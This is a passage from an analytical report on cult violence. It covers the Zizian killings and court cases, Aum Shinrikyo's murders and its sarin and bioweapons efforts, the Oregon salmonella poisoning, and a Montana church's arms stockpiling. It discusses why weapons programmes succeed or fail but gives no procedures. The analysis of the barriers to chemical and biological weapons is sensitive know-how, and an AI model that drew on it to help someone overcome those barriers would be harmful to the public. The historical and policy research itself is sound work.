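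That conclusion doesn't follow from the theory. The policy works only if the other side can predict it, so it cannot deter a landlord who has never heard of it. The theory also gives no reason to treat a demand for rent as blackmail. But people who did see it that way could come to believe that every concession invites further attacks.

In 2019 LaSota and three others protested in robes and masks outside a Center for Applied Rationality retreat. Police responded in force because they wrongly believed the protesters were armed. The protesters accused the center's staff of making false reports, and an anonymous member of the community published a warning that called the protesters a cult. Each side now had evidence that the other was dangerous, as in Bromley's account of polarisation.

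### The six deaths and the court cases

Some of the group later lived in converted trucks on land in Vallejo, California, owned by Curtis Lind, who sued them for unpaid rent. In November 2022, by Lind's account, several of them called him over to fix a leak and then attacked him with knives and a sword. He shot two of them, killing Emma Borhanian. Prosecutors charged the other two accused attackers, Dao and Leatham, with attempted murder and with murdering Borhanian, arguing that they were responsible for her death even though Lind fired the shot (Courthouse News, 2025). Manson's jury, by contrast, held him responsible for killings by people he had sent.

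Michelle Zajko's parents died in their Pennsylvania home on New Year's Eve 2022, her thirtieth birthday. In January 2025, somebody killed Lind, who was due to testify against Dao and Leatham. Three days later, border agent David Maland stopped a car in Vermont carrying Teresa Youngblut and Ophelia Bauckholt. Maland and Bauckholt died in the gunfight that followed.

| Death | Person charged with murder | Position in late 2026 |
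|---|---|---|
| Emma Borhanian | Dao and Leatham | Trial due to start in January 2027 |
| Richard and Rita Zajko | Michelle Zajko | Charged in June 2026; she had earlier denied killing them |
| Curtis Lind | Maximilian Snyder | No verdict |
| David Maland | Teresa Youngblut | Pleaded not guilty; prosecutors seek the death penalty |
| Ophelia Bauckholt | Nobody | Died in the exchange of fire with border agents |

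No court had convicted anyone of these deaths by late 2026. Youngblut's case had its first hearing in more than a year that September (Keays, 2026, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*). Prosecutors say Youngblut drew a handgun and fired at least twice. In a July filing, the defence questioned the "accuracy and forthrightness" of the officers' accounts (Keays, 2026, *‘Substantial concerns’*).

Some reporting states as fact what courts have not decided. Courthouse News refers to killings that LaSota's "followers have carried out", while noting in the same sentence that she has not been charged with any of them. She faces gun and trespassing charges in Maryland and a federal charge of having guns while a fugitive. A judge has ordered an evaluation of whether she is fit to stand trial. In a 2025 letter quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Zajko wrote that she and her friends "aren't a murder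 cult" and objected to comparisons with the Manson Family.

### Whether anyone gave orders

The public evidence suggests that some of the accused cooperated, but it does not include an order from LaSota. Federal prosecutors allege that Zajko bought the gun that killed Maland and gave it to Youngblut. Snyder and Youngblut appear to have applied for a marriage licence together. Friends could do these things without direction from a leader.

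The Pennsylvania case contains the most detailed allegation of planning. According to Law&Crime's *Mother trying to 'bury the hatchet' with her daughter killed*, prosecutors say that after her parents' deaths Zajko wrote a list of mistakes, including leaving shell casings behind and failing to have someone stay in Vermont to send fake messages from the phones left there. If the list is genuine and means what prosecutors think, several people were supposed to have separate tasks, but it doesn't establish who assigned them. VTDigger's *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged* (2026) quotes the district attorney, Tanner Rouse, as saying that he did not know who Zajko's co-conspirators were, that he had no "smoking gun", and that the motive was hard to establish. Zajko has suggested in court filings that her father may have killed her mother and then himself.

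LaSota was staying at the same hotel as Zajko when police briefly detained Zajko in January 2023, and LaSota was charged with obstructing the investigation. Her presence is a reason to ask what she knew, but it does not show that she gave any instructions.

The other deaths can be explained without a leader's order. The people who allegedly attacked Lind in 2022 were facing eviction. Prosecutors say his killer wanted to stop him from testifying, a motive any loyal friend of the defendants might have had. Nobody could have planned the traffic stop in Vermont, though someone could have told members beforehand never to surrender. Shared beliefs may have made resistance seem right in each case. Open Vallejo's *How a California math genius spiraled into Zizian ideology and violence* (2025) found that Leatham's court filings showed devotion to veganism and an apparent refusal to recognise California's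 courts as legitimate. But most of those filings date from before or after the attack on Lind, and stabbing a landlord does not follow from either belief.

More evidence about the Zizians may still emerge. Investigators had little to connect Manson with the Tate murders until Atkins talked to fellow prisoners and Kasabian agreed to testify. No insider has yet given public testimony of that kind about the Zizians, and prosecutors may have messages that will become public only at trial.

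### How explicit direction has to be

Manson needed only one deputy who understood that he wanted people dead, and others who would obey that deputy. Kasabian set out on the first night without knowing what would happen. Once there, each person had to decide whether to take part while friends were already killing, and refusing then was probably harder than refusing an order given calmly at the ranch.

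Members did not always carry out a clear order to kill. Kasabian sabotaged the planned murder in Venice by knocking on the wrong door, and Atkins and Grogan did not look for the right one. Peoples Temple members in Georgetown ignored an order to kill the Concerned Relatives. In both cases the leader was absent, and no one present was ready to begin the attack.

Followers probably need less direction to kill when they already have a reason of their own. Manson's followers had no quarrel with Tate or the LaBiancas, and they seem unlikely to have chosen either house on their own. The people accused of attacking Lind had a dispute with him, and Snyder's alleged motive was to protect friends from Lind's testimony. If the charges are true, these killings may have required only a shared sense of being under attack, weapons, and a few trusted friends.

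## How Aum Shinrikyo turned to killing and put skilled members to weapons work

Like the Manson Family, Aum Shinrikyo began with a few trusted members killing one victim at a time. But within about a year of its first murder, it had set up laboratories to make weapons that could kill thousands. This work required scientists, money, buildings and great secrecy.

The fullest account of how this happened is *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012), by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his team interviewed former members between 2008 and 2012, mostly in prison. They also used trial testimony and the work of Ian Reader, a scholar of Japanese religions.

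### The death that Aum hid

Asahara opened a yoga school in Tokyo in 1984 with about fifteen followers, some of them capable young women bored with office jobs. A magazine photograph that seemed to show him floating in the air attracted more people in 1985. From 1986 the most committed followers became renunciates, who cut ties with their families and gave Aum everything they owned. Aum had 390 renunciates by the end of 1989.

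Aum's violence began as religious discipline. In mid-1988 Asahara told his wife, Tomoko, who had little interest in religion, to join. When she refused, he hit her fifty times with a cane and shut her in a dark room for seven weeks. She later said he had done her good, because she would never have joined otherwise. Wessinger thinks harsh practices like these prepared members for worse violence, since some had both suffered them and forced them on others.

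In the autumn of 1988 a member named Terayuki Majima died during an exercise in cold water. Most accounts call this an accident, but Wessinger writes that Majima had wanted to leave and that others forced him into the water. Aum was seeking registration as a religious organisation, which would bring tax advantages and some protection from official interference. According to later testimony by Kiyohide Hayakawa, a senior member, Asahara told a meeting that publicity would make Aum lose momentum and asked for opinions. Tomoko suggested not reporting the death if they could make sure nobody would discover it, and nobody disagreed. They burned the body, crushed the bones and scattered the ashes in a lake.

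Asahara apparently did not have to order any of this. Much like the leaders of Heaven's Gate, he asked his followers for advice when they could all tell what he wanted, which made the decision partly theirs. The decision was disastrous because Aum might have survived the news of an accident, but now it had a crime to hide, and anyone who knew about it could go to the police.

### Two murders in 1989

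Sanae Ouchi, who had watched the burning, told her brother Toshihiro the secret almost at once, then confessed this to Asahara. Asahara called in Toshihiro, who promised to keep quiet.

Shuji Taguchi, a friend of Majima's who had taken part in the cover-up, lost faith in Aum and decided to leave in February 1989. Asahara had him tied up in a shipping container. He then sent five men, including Hayakawa and Toshihiro Ouchi, to find out whether Taguchi had changed his mind. When they reported that he had not, Asahara told them to kill him, and they strangled him. Ouchi had helped kill him to protect a secret that Ouchi had learned about five months earlier.

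That August the Tokyo government registered Aum after its members besieged officials with protests and threatened to sue. One condition was that members could leave freely.

The lawyer Tsutsumi Sakamoto, who represented members' families, met Aum's representatives on 31 October 1989 and told them he would make his findings public. Asahara chose six men to kill him. They planned to catch him on his way home and make his death look natural, but the day they picked was a public holiday and Sakamoto had not gone to work. Early the next morning they broke into his home and killed him, his wife and their one-year-old son, because they thought any survivor would expose them.

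Asahara assured the killers that the family would be reborn in a higher world. A few days later he called them together again, and an aide read aloud a section of the criminal code that carried the death penalty. Nobody mentioned Sakamoto, but the killers almost certainly understood that the penalty could apply to them.

### How complicity worked

Robbins lists irreversible acts among the ways a volatile group builds commitment. Joining Aum was partly reversible, because a renunciate who left lost money but could still find a job and see their family. After a murder, a member who went home faced prison or execution if anyone talked, and the others had reason to fear he would talk. Philipp Bleek, a weapons proliferation specialist who worked on the early stages of Danzig's project, argues in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the early crimes made it hard for the inner circle to think of leaving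 and weakened their inhibitions about the next crime.

Killing in groups made it harder to object. At his trial, Toshihiro Ouchi said Asahara always used several people for a crime, so that each watched the others. Each assumed somebody else would protest if something was wrong. Nobody did, and members took part in one crime after another without a clear sense of having decided to.

Asahara also dealt quickly with signs of guilt. Tomomasa Nakagawa, a doctor who had been a renunciate for only about two months when he helped kill the Sakamotos, became nervous and depressed afterwards. Asahara had him shut for a month in a cell barely big enough to lie down in, where videos of Asahara's sermons played day and night. Nakagawa later told Danzig and colleagues that the treatment had built up his trust in Asahara. When they asked whether he had regretted any of the later violence while he was in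 Aum, he said that "unfortunately" he had not. Another of the killers, Satoru Hashimoto, was just as upset, and Asahara simply embraced him.

Police did not solve the Sakamoto murders until 1995, and Bleek thinks the lack of consequences emboldened Aum's leaders. If police had arrested the killers in 1989, Aum would have lost several of the people who later ran its weapons work.

Complicity does not explain everything. Four of the five men who killed Taguchi also took part in the Sakamoto murders. The first murder may have made them more willing to commit the second, but Asahara may also have picked them again because they had always been the most willing. Nakagawa does not appear in accounts of either earlier death, so he did not need to be implicated in a previous crime before helping with the Sakamoto murders.

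Complicity did not always keep people in the group, either. Kazuaki Okazaki, who took part in both murders, fled around the time of the 1990 election with about $1.5 million of Aum's money. He then bargained with Asahara to keep some of it in return for his silence. Unlike Taguchi, who had announced that he was leaving while Aum could still lock him up, Okazaki got away first and could then use what he knew to protect himself.

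### The dispute about the 1990 election

Aum ran 25 candidates in the parliamentary election of February 1990, and all of them lost. The campaign cost about $7 million. It also took renunciates out of the communes for weeks, and many of them returned to their old lives after seeing the outside world again. That spring, Asahara invited members to a retreat on the island of Ishigaki, where reporters followed them and asked whether they were planning mass suicide. About 1,000 people attended, and many became renunciates there, which helped replace those who had left.

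Bleek thinks the defeat triggered Aum's change from wanting to survive the apocalypse to wanting to start it. The timing supports this, since Aum first tried to poison the public within weeks of the defeat.

Reader gives the election less weight. A review of his 1996 book *A Poisonous Cocktail* lists it alongside continuing media attacks, Asahara's unchallengeable power, and increasingly specific prophecies that would discredit him if they failed. The reviewer adds the isolating and bonding effect of the crimes. In a later chapter, summarised by Bromley and Melton, Reader argues that Aum first used violence against its own members and that each act led to others.

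The interviews partly support Reader's view. Fumihiro Joyu, one of Aum's most senior members, told Danzig's team that Asahara had decided in 1989 to hasten the end of the world and had told him to prepare to turn Aum into a military organisation. Asahara then saw the election as a peaceful way to take control of Japan, and said that losing would be a sign from the gods to proceed with the destruction. Nakagawa also recalled Asahara asking about the strongest poison when he decided to have Sakamoto killed, three months before the vote.

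If Joyu is right, the defeat set off a plan that Asahara already had. But Joyu was recalling these conversations some twenty years later, knowing what had followed, and nobody else seems to have confirmed them. The election is still the best explanation of why Aum attacked the public in the spring of 1990, but it does little to explain why Aum kept trying for another five years, especially since Bleek finds that no particular outside event led it to resume the biological work in 1992.

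### From Ishigaki to the Tokyo subway

In late 1990, police arrested several Aum leaders over a land purchase, and the group, fearing a raid, stopped its weapons work and dismantled its laboratories. It resumed the work in 1992 and made its first sarin in 1993. That June, another member died during religious exercises, and the leaders hid his death as they had hidden Majima's.

By 1994 Aum was holding many of its members by force. About 25 people managed to leave that year. Tomomitsu Niimi, who had helped kill both Taguchi and the Sakamotos, set up a team to catch defectors and find suspected traitors. Some of those it caught spent weeks handcuffed in freight containers. Ikuo Hayashi, a heart surgeon, gave uncooperative members electric shocks to erase their memories. Wessinger reports that about twenty members had permanently disappeared by the end of the year.

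In June 1994 Aum declared its own government, with Asahara as "sacred ruler". On 27 June its members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing seven people. The Tokyo court that sentenced Asahara in 2004 found that he had meant to kill other residents as well as a judge, according to WorldWide Religious News' *Breakdown of district court ruling on Aum guru Asahara*. On 20 March 1995 members released sarin on subway trains at rush hour, killing thirteen people. The court also found that Asahara and his aides had planned this attack in a limousine only two days earlier.

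Aum's immediate aims in the two gas attacks were to disrupt a lawsuit and a police raid, but the court, quoted in Japan Times Weekly, attributed the murders as a whole to an "illusory ambition" to militarise Aum and rule Japan.

### Recruiting scientists and doctors

Many Aum members came from universities where Asahara had lectured. The most important scientists first came to Aum between 1986 and 1989, before the weapons work began. As far as the evidence shows, Aum did not recruit them to make weapons.

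Several of them wanted explanations that science had not given them. Nakagawa had fallen into altered states of consciousness that confused him. Masami Tsuchiya, a chemistry student, had feelings of déjà vu that his teachers could not explain. At his first session at an Aum centre, in 1989, he felt himself leave his body while looking at a photograph of Asahara. When his parents later locked him in their house, he escaped to Aum. Hideo Murai lost interest in his research job at a steel company after two years, and then read Aum's books on yoga and psychic powers.

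| Member | Background | Office in Aum's "government" | Part in crimes or weapons work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hideo Murai | Physics graduate, steel-company researcher | Science and Technology | Oversaw weapons work; both 1989 murder plots |
| Kiyohide Hayakawa | Engineer at a construction firm | Construction | Both 1989 murder plots; sought weapons in Russia |
| Seiichi Endo | Graduate student in virus research | Health and Welfare | Led the biological programme |
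| Masami Tsuchiya | Master's degree in chemistry | None listed | Chief chemist |
| Tomomasa Nakagawa | Doctor | Asahara's household | Sakamoto murders; helped with weapons work |
| Ikuo Hayashi | Heart surgeon | Treatment | Subway attack; shocks to members |
| Fumihiro Joyu | Engineer, briefly at Japan's space agency | Foreign Affairs | No direct part in the violence; jailed in a perjury case |

These members had given up good careers. Hayakawa turned down an offer from a well-known Tokyo company to keep working for Aum's Osaka branch. By the time Asahara wanted weapons, they lived in his communes, owned nothing and had spent years following his instructions. He could assign a chemist to a laboratory much as he assigned other members to print books, and he didn't need to recruit outsiders to make poison.

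### Rank, rivalry and secrecy

Aum's 1994 government had 22 ministries, each headed by a senior member who answered to Asahara, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project. The ministries cannot have led to the first murder, which happened five years earlier, or to the weapons work, which began four years earlier. Most of the ministers already held power before they received their titles.

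Aum's religious ranks were older and probably mattered more. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Hikari no Wa Timeline*, on a group Joyu later founded, reports ten ranks of renunciates. Members rose by showing devotion to Asahara and enduring extreme religious exercises, not by being good at their jobs. Asahara alone judged their progress, so a scientist who wanted a higher position had to please him.

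Asahara's lieutenants competed for his approval. When he decided to kill Sakamoto, Okazaki ranked highest among the men he chose, and Hayakawa and Murai both wanted Okazaki's place. Danzig and colleagues cite an account in which several of the planners were eager because the murder would prove their loyalty and help them rise. The World Religions and Spirituality Project reports that rivals also suggested new victims to win Asahara's favour. This rivalry made Aum more dangerous than a group that relied only on its leader's ideas, because ambitious aides had a reason to propose crimes he had not thought of.

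Some high-ranking members had no part in the killing. Hisako Ishii, officially second to Asahara, had helped dispose of Majima's remains, but the leaders kept her out of the murders and the weapons work. Joyu thought Asahara did not trust women with secrets. Nakagawa, the women's doctor, said the women knew about the weapons programme and disliked it, but had no influence over it.

Bleek estimates that about a dozen members of the inner circle personally carried out the murders and attacks. Others staffed the weapons plants, probably often without knowing what the plants were for. Japanese courts convicted more than a hundred members of various crimes, so the dozen had considerable help, some of it criminal. Aum's leaders kept the parts of the organisation separate, and even many senior members seem not to have known how large the weapons programme was.

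Insiders kept secrets from each other too. Before becoming a renunciate, Nakagawa asked Endo about his laboratory, and Endo reacted so defensively that each man suspected the other of having secret orders from Asahara, though they went on working together. A member in their position could not easily judge what his own work was for, and asking about it could look disloyal.

### What the testimony can show

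Most of the evidence about motives comes from people who had been convicted or might be. Their testimony is strongest where several of them separately described the same thing, such as who attended a meeting or who went to Sakamoto's home. Testimony about what someone felt or believed is much harder to check.

Danzig's team held 25 interviews, but 20 were with Nakagawa or Tsuchiya. The prison limited interviews to half an hour at first and later to an hour, and it did not allow recordings. Endo, who had run the biological programme, did not talk to the team. Nakagawa also commented on drafts of the report, which probably corrected some errors but gave him more influence over the account than the other participants had.

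The courts heard little or nothing from the two people who knew most. A man stabbed Murai to death in April 1995, before any trial, and Asahara rarely spoke in court. *A Pivotal Year*, a reporter's account of the Aum cases, says Asahara had sometimes given orders through Murai. The Independent's *Japanese cult leader sentenced to death* reports that the judges found Asahara guilty on all 13 charges, covering 27 deaths. But a finding that Asahara gave the orders does not settle how willingly his followers obeyed them.

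### Why skilled members complied

Belief is the best-supported motive. Hayashi testified, "We thought we could serve the world through our work for Asahara." Fair Observer's *Aum Shinrikyo’s Spiritual Journey From Meditation to Mass Murder* (2015) argues that such men were sincere believers and that talk of "brainwashing" misrepresents them. It also argues that they encouraged Asahara and helped develop the teachings that justified killing. Their sacrifices to join the group support the claim that they were sincere. But Aum had about 1,100 renunciates by 1995, and most of them killed nobody, so belief alone cannot explain who did.

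Members who knew about Taguchi had good reason to fear Aum itself, and many members also feared its supposed enemies. Leaders quieted doubts about the weapons by saying that Aum needed them to defend itself. Tsuchiya wrote in a statement to the court that he had thought much of what Aum did was defensive. He may have been sincere, but he was a chemist on trial for making nerve gas and had an obvious reason to say so.

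The evidence that ambition was a motive is good for the Sakamoto murders, when Asahara's lieutenants were openly competing for rank. It is weaker for the scientists, although people who could rise only by pleasing Asahara would have hurt their chances of advancement by refusing him a weapon.

Scientific curiosity has the least direct support as a motive. Aum's members were fascinated by futuristic weapons, and several went to an archive in Serbia to study the inventor Nikola Tesla's writings on machines that could cause earthquakes. Murai, who had been bored in industry, went on to direct a large, well-funded research programme. He may have enjoyed it, but he died without explaining his motives, and none of the scientists Danzig's team interviewed is on record as giving curiosity as his reason for making weapons.

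In July 2000 a Tokyo court sentenced Kenichi Hirose, a physics specialist who had worked on the biological programme, and Toru Toyoda to death for their part in the subway attack. According to an Asahi Shimbun report reproduced by CESNUR, the judge found that they had carried out Asahara's orders and had also acted of their own volition, which they denied. The court could decide whether they were responsible without working out how much each motive had mattered.

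A person's motives could also change. Nakagawa was elated when Asahara chose him to kill Sakamoto, miserable afterwards, and obedient after a month in a cell. By 2016 he had spent more than twenty years away from Aum. Japan Today's *Ex-Aum cult member on death row calls founder 'criminal' in memoir* (2016) reports that he was then calling Asahara a criminal who had turned a religious group into one that made chemical weapons and murdered people. VICE quotes Danzig as saying that life inside such a group leaves members "without any independent reference". Nakagawa's distress in 1989 suggests that he had not completely lost his own sense of right and wrong, but he could turn only to Asahara, who had ordered the murders.

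## What groups that sought biological and chemical weapons achieved

Aum's scientists worked for Asahara for years but achieved very little of the mass destruction he wanted. As far as anyone knows, Aum's biological attacks harmed nobody. Its nerve gas killed about twenty people and injured many more.

### What Aum had and what it did

A US Senate study cited by Bleek put Aum's total resources in 1995 at more than $1 billion, though other estimates are as low as about $300 million. Aum spent about $10 million on biological work over six years. It owned buildings where its staff could work unobserved and had members trained in medicine, chemistry and virology.

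A glossary published with Bleek's paper counts six biological attacks and twelve chemical ones between 1990 and 1995. In the biological attacks, members released what they hoped was botulinum toxin or anthrax. Some birds and pets may have died after one release, but nobody has established why. Members also accidentally exposed themselves and did not get sick. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news report on the study by Danzig and colleagues, describes a member who nearly drowned in a vat of supposed botulinum toxin and showed no sign of botulism.

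The two sarin attacks killed 20 people at the time, and later deaths bring the total to 22. Counts of the injured in Tokyo range from about 1,000 to more than 6,000, probably because the higher counts include people who went to hospital frightened but hardly exposed. *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* (1996) estimated that a more competent attack on the subway could have caused tens of thousands of casualties.

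Even the attacks that killed people mostly failed to achieve their immediate aims. According to Fox News' *Study*, another report on Danzig's research, the judges Aum was trying to kill in Matsumoto survived. The people who died were local residents. The subway attack did not prevent the police raids. Most of Aum's attempts to poison individual opponents also failed.

### Tacit knowledge as a barrier

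Laboratory work depends heavily on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily get from written instructions. Bleek compares it to riding a bicycle, where a textbook would be little use to someone who had never tried to balance. Biological work needs a lot of this skill because living organisms behave unpredictably, and experience with one kind may not help with another.

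Seiichi Endo, the head of Aum's biological programme, had studied viruses, but most of the work required experience with bacteria. Asahara had no scientific training and may not have realised that the difference mattered.

The right expert would not have been enough either. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) argues that a programme's success also depends on how people organise and manage the work. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) discusses her later book of the same name, which draws on interviews with former Soviet and American weapons scientists. One of her examples of how little a publication conveys is a controversial influenza study that filled eight pages in *Science* but took the team ten years to prepare and four years to carry out.

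Her book also compares Aum with four governments, all of which had more money and found biological weapons difficult.

| Biological programme | Time and money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | About 60 years, $35 billion | A large stockpile, but little from its most ambitious research |
| United States | 27 years, $700 million | A small arsenal that did not meet the military's needs |
| Iraq | 20 years, more than $80 million in the last five | Ineffective bombs |
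| South Africa | 12 years, more than $30 million | Poisons for assassinations |
| Aum Shinrikyo | 6 years, about $10 million | No known casualties |

This is good evidence that money cannot quickly buy the necessary skill. But the political scientist Jacques Hymans, a reviewer in the roundtable, complains that the book never defines success. It treats the South African programme as a failure, although death squads used its poisons, which was mainly what the government had wanted. A programme that falls short of an army's needs can also endanger many civilians. Hymans points to an accidental leak of anthrax from a Soviet facility in 1979, which might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the town.

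### How Aum's organisation made the work harder

According to Eden and colleagues, the secret programmes in the book shared several weaknesses. Leaders chose people for loyalty over scientific qualifications, fear influenced decisions, and the need to avoid detection determined how people worked. Aum had all of these problems and lacked the support a government can give its scientists.

Danzig's team found that the senior members running the weapons work often exaggerated its progress to win Asahara's favour. They were closely involved in the daily work, and some drove the trucks in attacks. This helped keep the programme secret, but it also meant that they were judging their own performance when they reported on the work.

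Haste made this worse. Within weeks of losing the 1990 election, Aum released its first biological product in public, although its own limited tests had not clearly shown that the product was poisonous. Such a result would normally be a reason for a laboratory to stop and find out what was wrong, but anyone in Aum who suggested stopping would have been obstructing the guru's orders.

Secrecy also meant that the staff could not consult outside specialists without risking exposure. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks secret programmes suffer especially badly because they restrict how knowledge spreads. Aum lost practical know-how when it moved its work from Tokyo to the Mount Fuji area for security. It also shelved the programmes several times after police action.

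Aum's leaders were easily distracted as well. Members took an interest in plasma guns and in mirrors several miles wide that would reflect the sun's rays from space. They also bought land in Australia to look for uranium for nuclear weapons. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016), who studied Aum's chemical and nuclear efforts, blame fantastical thinking, ideological limits on the work, and capricious leadership.

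### Why the chemical work went further

Asahara ran the chemical and biological programmes in the same secretive and impatient way, so Aum's organisation cannot explain why only the chemical one killed people. Danzig thinks the main difference is the kind of skill each requires. At the launch of his study, he said that a properly trained chemist can follow written instructions, while growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel". Danzig and colleagues suggest that chemists generally need less time than biologists, and that building a nuclear weapon takes longer still.

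Aum's experience alone can't establish this, because Aum may simply have had a better chemist than biologist. Tsuchiya, the chief chemist, was working in his own field, and Endo was not. But history supports Danzig. Armies used chemical weapons on a large scale in the First World War, whereas the American and Soviet biological programmes struggled for decades.

Even Aum's chemical work took about three years to produce sarin, including the time when the group had shut that work down. Aum also never learned to control whom its weapons would hit.

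### The food poisoning in Oregon

The Rajneeshpuram attack had a much smaller aim. Rajneesh's followers bought land in Oregon in 1981 and incorporated a city there, according to *Intentional Salmonellosis from Salad Bars* (1997), but faced a challenge to its charter. In 1984 they wanted to win two of the three seats on the county's governing body and feared they would not have enough votes, so some of the commune's leaders decided to make voters in The Dalles, the county's largest town, too ill to vote.

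*A large community outbreak of salmonellosis caused by intentional contamination* (1997) reports that 751 people fell ill with salmonella in two waves in September and October 1984, most of them after eating at ten restaurants. Forty-five were hospitalized, and nobody died. A criminal investigation later found that members of a religious commune had deliberately contaminated food. Salmonella from a laboratory at the commune was indistinguishable from the outbreak strain.

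The commune harmed more people with a biological agent than Aum did because its task was much easier. It wanted to make people temporarily ill, and it already had a medical laboratory. Aum's leader wanted mass death, and the group had to develop an ability that none of its members had. Philip Egert, another reviewer in the roundtable, places the Oregon attack at the opposite end of the scale from the Soviet programme.

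The attack still failed politically, because the commune did not win the seats. Rajneeshpuram's members gave 751 people food poisoning, but that is weak evidence that they could have killed that many if they had wanted to.

### Rosenau's and Bleek's readings

The bibliography *CBRN Annotated Bib* observes that Aum is cited both by people who think terrorists are unlikely to carry out biological or chemical attacks and by people who think such attacks are likely. Those who think attacks are unlikely emphasise how little Aum achieved for its money, while those who think they are likely emphasise that it managed to make nerve gas at all.

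Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, infers that deadly biological attacks may be much harder to carry out than officials and journalists had often claimed, since Aum failed despite its resources and little interference from the Japanese authorities. Rosenau adds that cult-like groups seem the most interested in such weapons but may be the least able to make them, because a "paranoid, fantasy-prone and sometimes violent atmosphere" is bad for scientific judgement.

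Bleek agrees that these attacks are harder than people often suggest, and thinks Aum faced so many obstacles that overcoming one would not have been enough. But he blames Aum's bungling as much as the difficulty of the task, so a less inept group might do better. He is also struck that Aum kept trying after each failure, made some attempt to correct its mistakes, and relied on chemical weapons when the biological ones did not work. He therefore regards a failed attack as a warning that a more successful one may follow. Danzig similarly compares the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty but one is loaded.

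The main disagreement is over whether Aum's incompetence was bad luck or typical of such groups. If Rosenau is right, a group calm and open enough to run a good laboratory will seldom want to kill thousands of strangers. Aum was paranoid and violent but still made sarin, which counts against the strongest version of this view. But persistence helped Aum mainly in chemistry, and several years of repeated attempts in biology brought no clear improvement. Asahara's authority probably kept his scientists working after failures but also discouraged them from telling him why they had failed.

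Officials who exaggerate how easy biological and chemical weapons are to make may encourage people to try. Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, wrote that his organisation had considered such weapons because "the enemy drew our attention to them". A former senior member of his group said Asahara came to suspect that American warnings about biological weapons were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

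### What so few cases can support

After Aum's attacks, several American politicians and scholars predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with biological or chemical weapons within five or ten years. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) revisits these predictions about 25 years after Aum was active. Nothing on the scale they feared happened in that time. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist who worked on anthrax at an army laboratory, which fits the view that skill is the main barrier.

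Bleek counts Aum and the anthrax letters as the only two known attempts of their kind by anyone other than a government. A single failed programme says little about the odds. If every group with Aum's resources had an even chance of success, half of them would still fail. Even five failures in a row by unconnected groups would be compatible, at the usual 95 percent level, with a success rate as high as 45 percent:

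1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45

The same people carried out all six of Aum's biological attacks, with the same weaknesses, so the attacks do not count as six separate trials. The four government programmes are better evidence that the task is hard.

The small number of attempts may reflect choice as well as difficulty. Egert points out that terrorist organisations weigh time and resources, and can usually get quicker and more certain results with simpler weapons. If so, the lack of attacks since Aum is better evidence of what most groups prefer than of what they are capable of.

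The evidence about Aum must also be read with care. Leitenberg (1999), in *Aum Shinrikyo's efforts to produce biological weapons*, calls the subject a case study in "the serial propagation of misinformation". Later interviews supplied some of the missing information, but Bleek doubts one member's account of how much material the group made.

Researchers disagree about whether technological changes since the 1990s have made these weapons easier to build. George Mason University (2024) reports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that new tools, including AI, require new expertise. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) summarises a RAND paper whose authors no longer consider tacit knowledge a reliable safeguard.

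## Groups that armed for the apocalypse and did not attack

In the 1980s, two American groups that expected the apocalypse stockpiled guns, but neither carried out the mass killing that people nearby feared. The Church Universal and Triumphant, in Montana, attacked nobody. Members of the Covenant, the Sword, and the Arm of the Lord (CSA), in Arkansas, burned buildings, and one of them murdered two people, but the group never completed its largest plans. Bromley and Melton count both as groups that moved towards mass violence. Both groups had many of the features that scholars blame for killings elsewhere, so they are a useful test of those explanations.

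### The shelters in Montana

Elizabeth Clare Prophet had led the church since her husband's death in 1973. Members believed that "ascended masters", enlightened beings such as Jesus and the Buddha, spoke through her. In 1986 the church lost a court case against a former member and moved its headquarters from California to a ranch beside Yellowstone National Park. Late that year Prophet began describing a vision of the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse and warning of a Soviet nuclear attack. CDAMM's *Church Universal and Triumphant and The Summit Lighthouse*, an entry by her daughter Erin, a former church leader, suggests that the prophecies were connected to the lawsuit's challenge to her authority. If so, this was the kind of crisis that Dawson thinks leads to violence when leaders handle it badly.

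Members dug about 45 shelters in the area, the largest for 756 people, and the church spent an estimated $20 million, according to CBS News. Some sold their homes, quit their jobs and ran up credit card debt. Prophet named March and April 1990 as a "danger period" but never gave an exact date for the war.

The church's leaders also wanted guns, to defend the shelters if society collapsed. In 1989 federal agents arrested Vernon Hamilton, a church employee, in Spokane, Washington. High Country News (1999) reports that he had used a dead man's identity to buy rifles designed to pierce armour from a mile away. He also had a shopping list that included armoured personnel carriers, and a letter about equipping an army of 200, addressed to Edward Francis, the church's vice president and Prophet's husband. The rifles were legal to own, but Hamilton had used the false identity to hide their link to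 the church. Hamilton and Francis served short prison sentences. Prophet later told the Daily Inter Lake that she had been "pretty angry" with Francis.

Male staff had also bought several dozen assault rifles in the 1970s. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Reports*, Justice Department lawyers said that the church had hidden "large quantities" of arms for two decades and had moved them out of a shelter after the deaths at Waco in 1993.

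On the night of 15 March 1990, thousands of church members went into underground shelters. Leaders called it a practice run, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sect Orders Members Into Bomb Shelters* (1990). Both sides were frightened. The local sheriff had asked for federal help, and church members worried about attacks by skinheads or rogue National Guard units. Prophet's son Sean, then a minister and board member, later told High Country News that "we could have ended up like Waco" if either side had made a mistake.

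### After the prophecy failed

The next morning some members came out with Geiger counters and found cars driving past as usual. When the danger period ended without a war, Prophet said that the world now faced twelve years of bad karma. She never admitted that the prophecy had failed. About a third of the members left. CDAMM reports that the rest either gave the prophecies a spiritual meaning or decided that their own efforts had prevented the disaster. Members could believe the second explanation because Prophet had always taught that prayer might avert the war. In 1992, 5,000 people attended the church's summer conference, its largest up to that time.

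Fuel tanks at the church's main shelter leaked 31,000 gallons in April 1990, and a judge stopped work on the site. The federal tax service later revoked the church's tax exemption. The church got it back in a 1994 settlement by agreeing to sell its weapons and not to own any or store them on its property.

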